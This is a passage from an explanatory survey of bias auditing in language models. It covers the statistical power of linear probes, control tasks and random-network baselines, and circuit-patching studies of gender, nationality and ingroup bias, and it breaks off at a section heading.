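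It is also unclear how much curvature matters in real models. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that distance along a curved surface is 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points better than straight-line distance at predicting whether two simulated personas will behave alike. The gain was 11 to 12 points for the pairs where the two distances differed most and about 1 point where the surface was nearly flat. This supports the idea that representations are curved, but doesn't show that the curvature would make a linear probe miss a bias. Hai and Li treat curvature as a qualitative explanation for language models because their estimates of it are off by 20% to 30% even on simulated data.

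### Checks on six language models

Hai and Li tested the formula on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT-base and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all small models by current standards. For each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), they wrote 340 pairs of sentences, such as "The man works as a doctor" and "The woman works as a doctor". Neutral sentences used "person" or "individual" in the same contexts and were given random group labels.

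On the pairs, all 24 combinations of model and attribute scored 1.000, although the measured separations ranged from 8 to 40. With cues in 30% of 300 sentences, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the formula's maximum of about 0.755. The researchers then varied the purity over nine values and predicted each curve from the separation measured on the pairs. The typical error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT.

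This agreement supports the part of the theory about purity but barely tests the part about separation, since at these values of $s$ the formula is almost exactly $1 - (1-\alpha)^2/2$, which does not depend on $s$. The random labels also guarantee that neutral sentences carry no information about the group, so much of the fit follows from how the researchers built the data. When they instead chose the $s$ that best fitted each curve, the values were between 3 and 8.3 in 22 of the 24 cases, mostly far below the measured ones. For age in GPT-2 XL, the measured separation was 39.8 and the fitted one was 5.9.

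The likely reason is that 300 sentences are too few to learn the best probe. Measured separation predicted which combinations scored higher at 30% purity (rank correlation 0.85), even though the formula allows almost no difference in their scores. Wider separation probably makes a good direction easier to learn. More flexible probes did worse at this sample size. A small neural network typically scored 0.015 below the linear probe, and a kernel classifier 0.068 below.

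The artificial sentences exaggerate the separation as well. When another language model paraphrased the pairs into more natural text, the separation fell by about half or more, from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen. For a separation of 2.8, the formula predicts an AUC of 0.977, and the measured AUC was 0.984. This is a single case, but here the prediction does depend on $s$. Templates can also distort tests of a model's outputs. According to *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, prompts that state group membership outright make models appear to classify text associated with White people as negative unusually often.

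### Underpowered or unbiased

An auditor should decide how strong a test must be before running it. Using Hai and Li's procedure, the auditor picks the smallest separation worth finding, measures the share of texts with cues, and calculates the required sample size. If the available sample is smaller, the auditor should report a null result as "underpowered", and can also add texts that carry cues and recalculate. If the sample is large enough, a null result is evidence against a linear signal of the chosen size or larger at that purity, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

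The rule also applies to tests of a model's decisions. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a common test of whether a classifier is equally accurate for two groups. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between the groups, the test reached 80% power only if their AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Even 2,000 cases were too few for a difference of 0.05, and groups of unequal size reduced the power further. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) had already concluded that standard bias datasets needed to be much larger to be useful for diagnosis.

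A non-significant result from a low-powered test doesn't show that a bias exists, either. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in essays students wrote with a language model's help, compared 21 essays with 20 in its neutral condition and found a gap of 0.22 standard deviations. The comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.88 or more. The paper attributes the non-significant result to insufficient power "rather than absent bias", but the test was too weak to show whether there was a bias.

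A null result is more useful when it is reported with the effect sizes it excludes. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. They then checked whether they could rule out a gap of 0.067 rank positions, the largest found in an earlier study where models ranked applicants for charitable aid. After collecting more data, they could rule it out for hiring, where any penalty for Black names was below 0.052 positions. In lending and triage the smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a gap of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed.

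They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50, but couldn't distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, uses a simpler safeguard. Its software labels any result based on fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample".

### How well the assumptions hold

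Independent evidence supports the assumption of bell-shaped clusters. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested probes on 24 datasets, six of them about gender, using activations from two Llama models and one Qwen model. The formula $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, with $s$ measured along the probe's own direction, closely matched the observed AUCs. Most score distributions were close to normal. Skewness was within 0.5 of the normal value for 73% of them, and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) was within 1 of the normal value for 79%. The results cover only datasets in which every text has a label the probe could detect, with no neutral texts mixed in.

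The midpoint assumption is less accurate. In 22 of Hai and Li's 24 combinations, the neutral sentences lay between the two groups, but typically about a quarter of the way from the midpoint to one group's centre. In the other two, religion in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, they lay beyond one of the centres. Hai and Li give a corrected formula for such offsets and say that the effects partly cancel. But with their own measurements for these two cases, the formula gives AUCs of about 0.60 and 0.57 at 30% purity, while the probes scored 0.722 and 0.716. The formula covers only the direction that best separates texts with cues, so the probes may have learned a different direction that handles neutral texts better.

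Neutral wording can also carry a gender. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) used a language model to study fiction and found that when "person" and "people" took on a gender, it was masculine about twice as often as feminine. Hai and Li found a similar problem in their own neutral sentences, such as "The person works as a nurse". When applied to these sentences, a probe trained only on sentences with explicit gender separated male-dominated occupations from female-dominated ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model.

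Random labels prevented this leak in the main experiment, but ordinary text has no such safeguard. When three quarters of the neutral labels were made to agree with the stereotype, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as explicit cues became rare, instead of falling to 0.5. Counting words like "she" therefore underestimates how much a probe can detect. Cues also vary in strength. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that a first name's position along a model's gender direction reflects how often women have that name, so an unusual or unisex name gives a weaker cue than "Mary" does.

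The theory also treats demographic information as if it were bias. A probe that detects gender in "She is a doctor" has found information a model needs to choose the right pronoun in the next sentence. Hai and Li acknowledge that detecting such information doesn't establish harm. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a user's race and gender changed the models' internal representation of the user's expertise but had little effect on the measured property of the answers. The same representations did influence the models' behaviour on other tasks, so a result from one task can't show whether they are harmless.

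## Probing experiments: reading a bias from activations

Probes take little compute to train, and researchers have used them to look for gender, political leaning and stereotyped language in many models. The probes often score high, but whether a high score is evidence of a bias depends on how the researchers built the probe and what they compared it with.

### Building a probe

The work starts with texts whose labels the researchers already know, such as résumés from women and from men. They run each text through the model without changing its weights and save the activations at one layer. Every token has its own activation, so they either take the one at the last token or average over the whole text. A logistic regression then turns the activation $x$ into a probability:

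$$p(\text{woman} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each entry of the activation, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both until the correct labels get high probabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularisation). For the invented résumés in the first section, $w = (-1, 1)$ and $b = 0$ would work. The junior woman, at (1, 3), gets $w \cdot x = 2$ and a probability of 0.88. The junior man, at (3, 1), gets −2 and 0.12.

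A probe trained on activations with 4,000 entries has 4,000 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred texts, so only its score on held-out texts is evidence that it works. If the texts share templates, a random split is not enough, because a template that mostly has one label in the training set will often have the same label in the test set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by sorting its scenarios into eight types, training each probe on seven and testing it on the eighth.

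Researchers then repeat the procedure at every layer. *It's How You Ask* (2026) did this for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 28 layers, using probes to predict a gender-associated feature of a message's wording and the gender of the name signed at the end. Both probes were at chance on the token embeddings that enter the first layer and peaked at layer 5, with an accuracy of 98.8% for the wording and 71.7% for the name. Reporting the best layer slightly overstates a probe's accuracy, because the highest of 28 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

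### The gender direction in word embeddings

The idea of reading bias from a direction predates today's language models. It comes from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one word's numbers from the other's in each pair, and extracted the direction $g$ that the ten differences had most in common.

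A word's position along such a direction measures its association with gender. On the simpler axis from "he" to "she", the occupations nearest the female end were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest the male end were maestro, skipper and protege. The positions agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (rank correlation 0.51). To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the gender component from every word that should be neutral:

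$$v' = \frac{v - (v \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert v - (v \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

The division restores the vector's length to 1. Afterwards "nurse" has no component along $g$, so its bias by this measure is zero.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender bias in a word embedding remained after debiasing. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and clustered them into two groups without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original lean 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy in recovering the original lean was 98.3% before debiasing and 88.9% afterwards. A second debiasing method, which collects gender in one entry of each word's vector during training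 so that users can drop it, did worse, leaving the classifier with 96.5% accuracy.

This is less surprising given how little the deletion changes the similarity between typical occupations. Removing the component along $g$ lowers the similarity $u \cdot v$ of two words by $(u \cdot g)(v \cdot g)$, before the vectors' lengths are restored. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that occupations had an average component of 0.08. For two typical occupations that lean the same way, the change is therefore about 0.006, on a scale where identical words score 1. After the deletion, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described such indirect bias, and Gonen and Goldberg measured how much of it survived.

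### Stereotyped sentences and political leaning

In a language model, activations depend on the whole text, so a probe can test for more than word associations. For *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, Dubey (2025) wrote 70 stereotyped sentences ("Women are too emotional to be CEOs") and 70 neutral ones ("The engineer solved the problem efficiently"), then trained a probe at each layer of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, to tell them apart. Accuracy on held-out sentences was 83.3% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 16, where the AUC was 1.

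The published accuracies are all multiples of 1/42, so the test set probably contained 42 sentences. A perfect score on 42 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 93%. A bigger problem is that the two kinds of sentence differ in more than stereotyping. One example makes a claim about a social group and the other describes an event, so a probe could separate them on that basis alone. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a tighter contrast. Each pair shares a context and a question and differs only in the final answer, which is either the one the context supports or the stereotyped one.

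Even a well-matched probe of this kind detects stereotyped text the model reads, not bias in the model's output. A content filter would also need to represent the difference between stereotyped and non-stereotyped text.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used probes to predict how far left or right US politicians are on a scale derived from voting records. They prompted three models, each with about 7 billion weights, to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, and trained a separate linear probe on each attention head (1,024 probes in Llama-2-7b). Across the three models, predictions from the best heads reached rank correlations of 0.846 to 0.861 with the true positions of held-out politicians. Nonlinear probes did about equally well.

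Much of this correlation could come from party membership alone. In recent Congresses, almost every Democrat votes to the left of almost every Republican. If the parties are equal in size, a probe that separated them perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would reach a correlation of 0.75. The measured correlations are higher, so the heads probably carry some information about differences within a party, but less than one would infer from the raw correlations.

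Kim and colleagues' better evidence comes from a transfer test. They prompted the models to write as 400 news outlets and applied the old probes without retraining. The combined predictions of the best 32 heads correlated with analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. A probe that had learned only facts about particular politicians could not have produced these correlations. A single left–right axis may still mix several political dimensions, so Hu, Yang and colleagues probe them separately in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*.

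Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used a much larger dataset of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, processed by Llama 3.1 8B. The probe's AUC for predicting the tweet author's party was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and reached 0.945. A simple difference of means at layer 18 reached only 0.715. The gap may arise because a trained probe can cancel noise. Suppose party shifts only the first entry of an activation, while the tweet's topic moves the first two entries up and down together. The difference of means uses only the first entry, which includes the noise from topic, but the probe can subtract the second entry to remove that noise. Tam instead takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, which is less likely because the probe also uses a single direction.

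When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The separation Tam reports for the probe corresponds to roughly 83% accuracy. The model therefore represents more about the author's party than its answers reveal, although the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on many thousands of labelled tweets and the model was given none.

Dubey, Tam, and Kim and colleagues probed only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and outside researchers cannot probe the leading closed models.

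### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word goes with which tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

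| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it memorises far better. Shrinking the network or adding a well-chosen penalty on its weights helps. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Anyone who uses probe accuracy to decide where a model represents gender could be misled in the same way.

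Shuffling the labels is a common substitute for Hewitt and Liang's check, but it doesn't always test for memorisation. Kim and colleagues shuffled the politicians' scores and got correlations of about 0.15. Each politician appears only once in their data, so nothing a probe memorises in training can help on the test half. The 0.15 is about what you would expect from picking the best of 1,024 probes when every true correlation is zero. The shuffle is still useful because it rules out lucky selection as the explanation for the 0.85 correlation with the real scores.

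A control works best when it targets the shortcut researchers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. A bias study could likewise shuffle gender labels only among sentences about the same occupation.

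### Random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so it found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should also run every analysis on a network with random weights.

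The test is simple. Train the probe on the real model, then on $B$ copies with random weights, and count the number $k$ of copies on which the probe does at least as well. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random copies, the result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four of them match the real model. The researchers first used this test on BERT, probing for whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

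Random networks do this well because their layers scramble the input the same way every time, so a probe can still learn what "awful" looks like after scrambling. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that training added anything beyond what the words already provide, though this doesn't mean that BERT has no information about sentiment. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers of a small model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. The trained model's final layers still did clearly better than the random ones, so in this case the model had added information about location.

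This baseline matters a great deal for bias probes. "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" differ in one word, so a random network would probably separate them too. Dubey reports no such comparison. A rise in accuracy from layer to layer is not enough by itself either. Tam read activations at the last token, where early layers have had little chance to gather information from the rest of the tweet, so some of the rise may reflect attention heads copying information about earlier words to that token.

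### Information the model does not use

A probe can pass both kinds of control and still detect information that has no effect on the output. *It's How You Ask* concludes that names contribute less to the model's later computation because the probe for names is weak. That doesn't follow, because the effect of names also depends on how later layers weight the signal, as with the invented résumés.

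*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) describes a language model that had fairly accurate information about demographic groups but made almost no use of it when it answered. The paper compared the differences between groups inside the model with the differences in real survey answers, and found one attention head whose activations matched the survey to a significant degree for all six types of attribute tested. A probe on this head came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error.

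Removing a probe's direction from the activations tests whether the model uses the attribute, but the test can mislead if the probe has found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studied this problem in Llama-2-7B using people's birth years, for which earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answers. If a probe's direction doesn't change them, the probe must have found the wrong one. The paper reports that probes without regularisation tend to favour directions that don't change the answers. When removal has no effect, a researcher should try a better probe before concluding that the model doesn't use the attribute.

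### Internal scores and biased decisions

Internal measures of bias may not predict a system's behaviour, so auditors still need to do the harder job of testing its decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared the two kinds of bias using word embeddings. Their internal score measures whether, for example, male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They made embeddings more and less biased, trained a system on each version, and measured that system's bias in one of two tasks: working out whom a pronoun refers to, or detecting hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, the internal score had a moderately high correlation with the system's bias in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

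Part of the problem was a mismatch between the measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in both measures and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. The correlation also depends on the choice of text. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a strong correlation when both scores came from the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation when the internal score came from a different one. Hai and Li suggest that the difference in purity between test sentences and ordinary text is another cause.

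The evidence for current models is mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure on a pre-trained model and on later tasks, and found that biases can carry over from one to the other. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models and found that the status they associated with Chilean surnames did not reliably affect their decisions. When asked to spread 100 points over possible levels of status, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. When it scored otherwise identical candidates, the surname made practically no difference. Five of the eight models met a preset standard for "no meaningful effect" (less than 0.1 standard deviations), and none of the other three clearly exceeded that limit.

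The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.20, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Nearly all the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little variation to predict. The near-zero effects are therefore the stronger finding. Abdullah X measured associations by asking the models rather than by reading activations, so the study is only indirectly relevant to probes. It does show that a model can hold a strong stereotype without acting on it, at least when the candidates' records give it better evidence.

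### What a positive probe supports

Dubey's result shows that a linear classifier can tell the study's stereotyped sentences from its neutral ones at layer 16 of GPT-2 Large. Testing the classifier on new templates would show whether the result holds for other sentences, and a comparison with random networks would show whether training produced the difference. None of this would establish that the model's decisions change with a person's gender. Establishing that requires counterfactual pairs, and linking the change to the direction the probe found requires an intervention.

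The same limit applies to the loan decisions in which Claude Sonnet 4 did not mention religion. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that probes on activations from a model's written reasoning can usually predict whether it will choose a stereotyped answer, so information relevant to a bias can be present while the model writes. But finding the applicant's religion in the activations from a loan decision would not show concealment, because the application is still in the prompt and some trace of it is to be expected. Concealment would require the network to represent that religion had affected the decision. A probe for that would need examples labelled by whether religion changed the outcome, which only an experiment on the decisions can provide.

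## Circuit experiments: tracing which components produce a bias

Probes can find information that a model does not use, so circuit experiments intervene on the network instead. Researchers run the model on two versions of a sentence, copy one internal value from the second run into the first, and compare the predictions with and without the copied value. They repeat this step, called patching, for many parts of the network to trace which ones pass a bias on to the output.

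### One sentence pair

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used patching to study gender bias in GPT-2. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%. They measured the bias by the ratio of the two:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

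With "nurse", the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" was 0.14, where a ratio of 1 would mean no preference. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To measure how much of this effect passes through one attention head, the researchers run the model on "The nurse said that" again, but replace the head's output with what it computed for "The man said that". If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect through that head is 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1. To measure the direct effect, they run the model on "The man said that" but keep the head's output from the "nurse" sentence. Statisticians developed this method, called causal mediation analysis, for problems such as measuring a drug's effect on a disease when the drug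 also causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the analysis separates the aspirin's effect on the disease from the drug's own.

One weakness is that grammar calls for "he" after "man", while only stereotype suggests "she" after "nurse". A head that carries gender from any subject to the pronoun would have a large indirect effect, even though the model needs such a head to write correct sentences.

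To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. In GPT-2 Small, patching just 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. The other 134 heads may still matter, because the total for all 144 includes many heads that reduced the effect and partly cancelled the others. Training produced most of the effect. In a copy of the network with random weights, the total effect was 0.07 on these sentences, compared with 0.25 in the trained model, and 0.12 on sentences like "The nurse said that", compared with 112 in the trained model.

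### Scoring every connection

For a finer analysis, researchers can study edges, the connections from earlier components to later ones through the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes (its heads and MLPs, plus the input and the output) and 32,491 edges, so patching the edges one at a time would take 32,491 runs for every sentence pair.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut called edge attribution patching. It starts with a clean sentence, a corrupted sentence and a metric $L$, such as the difference between the probabilities of "she" and "he". The true effect of patching an edge $E$ is

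$$\left|\,L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}})\,\right|,$$

where $e_{\text{corr}}$ is the edge's value on the corrupted sentence and "do" means that the researchers set the value by hand. The shortcut estimates this as

$$\left|\,(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}\,\right|.$$

The first factor is how much the edge's value changes between the two sentences. The second is the gradient on the clean sentence, the rate at which $L$ changes as the edge's value changes slightly. One run on each sentence gives all the values, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives all the gradients. The researchers average the scores over many sentence pairs, rank the edges and keep the top ones as the circuit.

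The estimate assumes that $L$ changes at a constant rate. Suppose an edge carries a single number that moves from 2 to 5, and $L$ rises by 0.1 per unit at 2, so the estimate is 0.3. If $L$ stops rising at 3, the true effect is 0.1. If $L$ is flat at 2 and starts rising at 3, the estimate is zero although the edge matters.

Such errors are common. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Even so, in two of three tasks, the top edges matched circuits worked out by hand better than the edges chosen by a slower method based on true patching. Syed and colleagues recommend using the shortcut to make a shortlist, then testing it with true patching.

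Later work corrects some of the errors. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this helps where $L$ is flat at the clean input. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network rather than to the patched component. They calculate a correction from how fast the gradient changes along the path of the patch. If the correction is about as large as the original estimate, the estimate is unreliable. Applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. The two bias studies described next used the uncorrected estimate.

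### Nationality, gender and "us versus them"

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for bias circuits in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They used prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities, and prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" for 320 professions to study gender bias. Their main metric is the total probability of the positive words, or the male words for gender, among the ten most likely next words. In the corrupted prompts, they replaced the nationality with "Abc" or with "Emirati", for which they had seen no bias.

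The top edges for nationality had little or no overlap with those for gender. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality prompts hardly changed their meaning, but the new top edges had minimal overlap with the original ones. The bias also changed, with GPT-2 Small's completions leaning positive for 141 nationalities instead of 92. The gender circuits were more stable, and most of their top edges stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompts to say that the doctor "did a miracle" and everyone "praised".

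In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied a bias between groups, in which models tend to write more positively after "we" than after "they". They combined 165 identities with four templates to make 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and tested the same three models plus Llama-3 8B. Their main metric uses a list of words rated for happiness from 1 to 9. Among the most likely next words, it adds up the probabilities of words rated above 6 and subtracts those of words rated below 4. They corrupted prompts in two ways, replacing either the identity with "abc" or "we" with "they".

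The researchers built separate circuits for the "we" prompts (ingroup) and the "they" prompts (outgroup). Each circuit therefore concerns how positive the next word is after one pronoun, not the gap between the two. The published next-word scores do not show the expected gap. Higher scores mean more positive words, yet the "they" prompts score higher in all four models (0.293 against 0.277 in GPT-2 Small). The researchers may have reversed the sign for these prompts but do not say so. Longer texts do show the bias. When each model wrote 30 more tokens for 75 matched pairs of prompts, the texts after "we" scored higher on average in all four models, by 0.057 to 0.108.

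### How localised the bias is

Both studies conclude that bias sits in a small part of the network. Chandna and colleagues base this on removing edges in order of rank. Their bias metric fell by 90% once they removed the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, or the top 60% in GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 Small, 40% is about 13,000 edges, which seems too many to call a small part of the network.

Prama and colleagues ran a stricter test. They kept only the 30 highest-ranked edges, removed all the others, and measured how far the score fell short of the full model's. They describe the recovered portion as substantial, but their figures for the "we" prompts suggest otherwise:

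| Model | Full model's score | Shortfall with 30 edges | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 39% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 14% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 19% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 36% |

For the "they" prompts, the share recovered was 15% to 31%. The 30 edges therefore account for a minority of the signal in every case. The study compares models by how much signal was not recovered, which makes Llama-2 look best here, but Llama-2 also had the least signal to recover. Still, fewer than one edge in a thousand reproduced 39% of the score in GPT-2 Small. That figure is hard to interpret without the score for no edges or for 30 random edges, since part of the score might remain in either case.

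When Prama and colleagues patched the top-ranked 5% of edges in GPT-2 Small and measured the model's predictions, the bias score fell by only 5.66%. They also plotted how the attribution score changed as they removed the top-ranked edges, and it fell by at least 90% within the first 5% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3. Removing the edges with the highest scores necessarily removes much of the total score, so this drop shows how unevenly the scores are spread but gives little information about how much bias remains.

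That last experiment, true patching with a random control, is the best evidence in the study. It compared patching the top 1% of edges with patching an equal number of randomly chosen active edges. In Llama-3, the top edges reduced the bias score by 35.6% and the random ones by 9.9%. Across the four models, the top edges had two to four times the effect of random ones. The ranking therefore identifies edges with more influence than most, but at least 64% of the score remained in every model. Patching the top 10% instead of the top 1% made no further difference in Llama-3.

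The studies also found bias in different layers of GPT-2 Small. Chandna and colleagues' top edges were mostly in layers 2 to 6, while Prama and colleagues' peaked around layers 8 and 9. This could be because they studied different biases, but results also differ for gender bias alone. Vig and colleagues found the most important heads in the middle layers, while Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, found them mainly in the last four. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues suggest that their results differed because they used sentences like "The nurse said that" instead of ones with an ambiguous pronoun. If so, each study has located the components that produce a bias in one kind of sentence, and a different test could identify others.

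### Overlap between circuits

Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges for "we" with the top 300 for "they". The sets shared 76% of their edges in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Random sets of 300 edges would share less than 1%, so chance does not explain the overlap. The researchers suggest that larger models handle the two cases more separately. However, some of the decline could come from a much stricter cut-off in the larger models, since 300 edges are almost 1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small but only 0.06% in Llama-3.

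Random edges are also a weak comparison, because some edges matter for almost any text. In GPT-2 Small, Chandna and colleagues' top edge for nationality runs from the last MLP directly to the output. In Llama-3, the top edge for both "we" and "they" connects the last two MLPs. A better comparison would be the circuit for an unrelated task.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* made that comparison for heads and MLPs in five models, with six tasks that included addition and science questions. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by an average of 0.56 (parts in both circuits, divided by parts in either). On that scale, the 76% in GPT-2 Small is 0.61 and the 33% in Llama-3 is 0.20, although edges and whole components are not strictly comparable. Circuits found for the same task by two different methods overlapped by only 0.23, so much of what a circuit contains may depend on the method rather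 than the task.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* measured how well circuits reproduce a model's behaviour and found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one without matching that behaviour well.

### What fine-tuning does to a circuit

A correct map of a bias may become inaccurate when the model is fine-tuned, even on unrelated text. Prama and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the complete works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to their prompts, and ranked the edges again. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top ingroup edges and 88% of its outgroup edges, but GPT-2 Large kept 10% of its outgroup edges, Llama-2 kept 2% of its ingroup edges, and Llama-3 kept about half of each set. Chandna and colleagues had also seen noticeable changes after training on Shakespeare, although they report that the bias stayed the same.

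In a second experiment, Prama and colleagues fine-tuned the models to reduce the gap between "we" and "they". GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top edges in every circuit. The researchers conclude that debiasing can change a model's behaviour while leaving the highest-ranked edges mostly the same. In Llama-3, none of the top ingroup edges survived, but the circuit built from both kinds of prompt kept 84% of its edges.

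Those two results for Llama-3 are hard to reconcile, since half of the prompts behind the combined circuit are ingroup prompts. Some of the movement may be noise in the ranking. To check, researchers could rank one model's edges twice with no fine-tuning in between, using a different half of the prompts each time, and see how much the two lists differ.

The two experiments show that a change in the circuit is a poor sign of a change in the bias. Unrelated training can replace most of the top edges, and nearly all of them can remain after training aimed at the bias. An auditor patching a bias would have to find the edges again after every model update.

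### Damage to language ability

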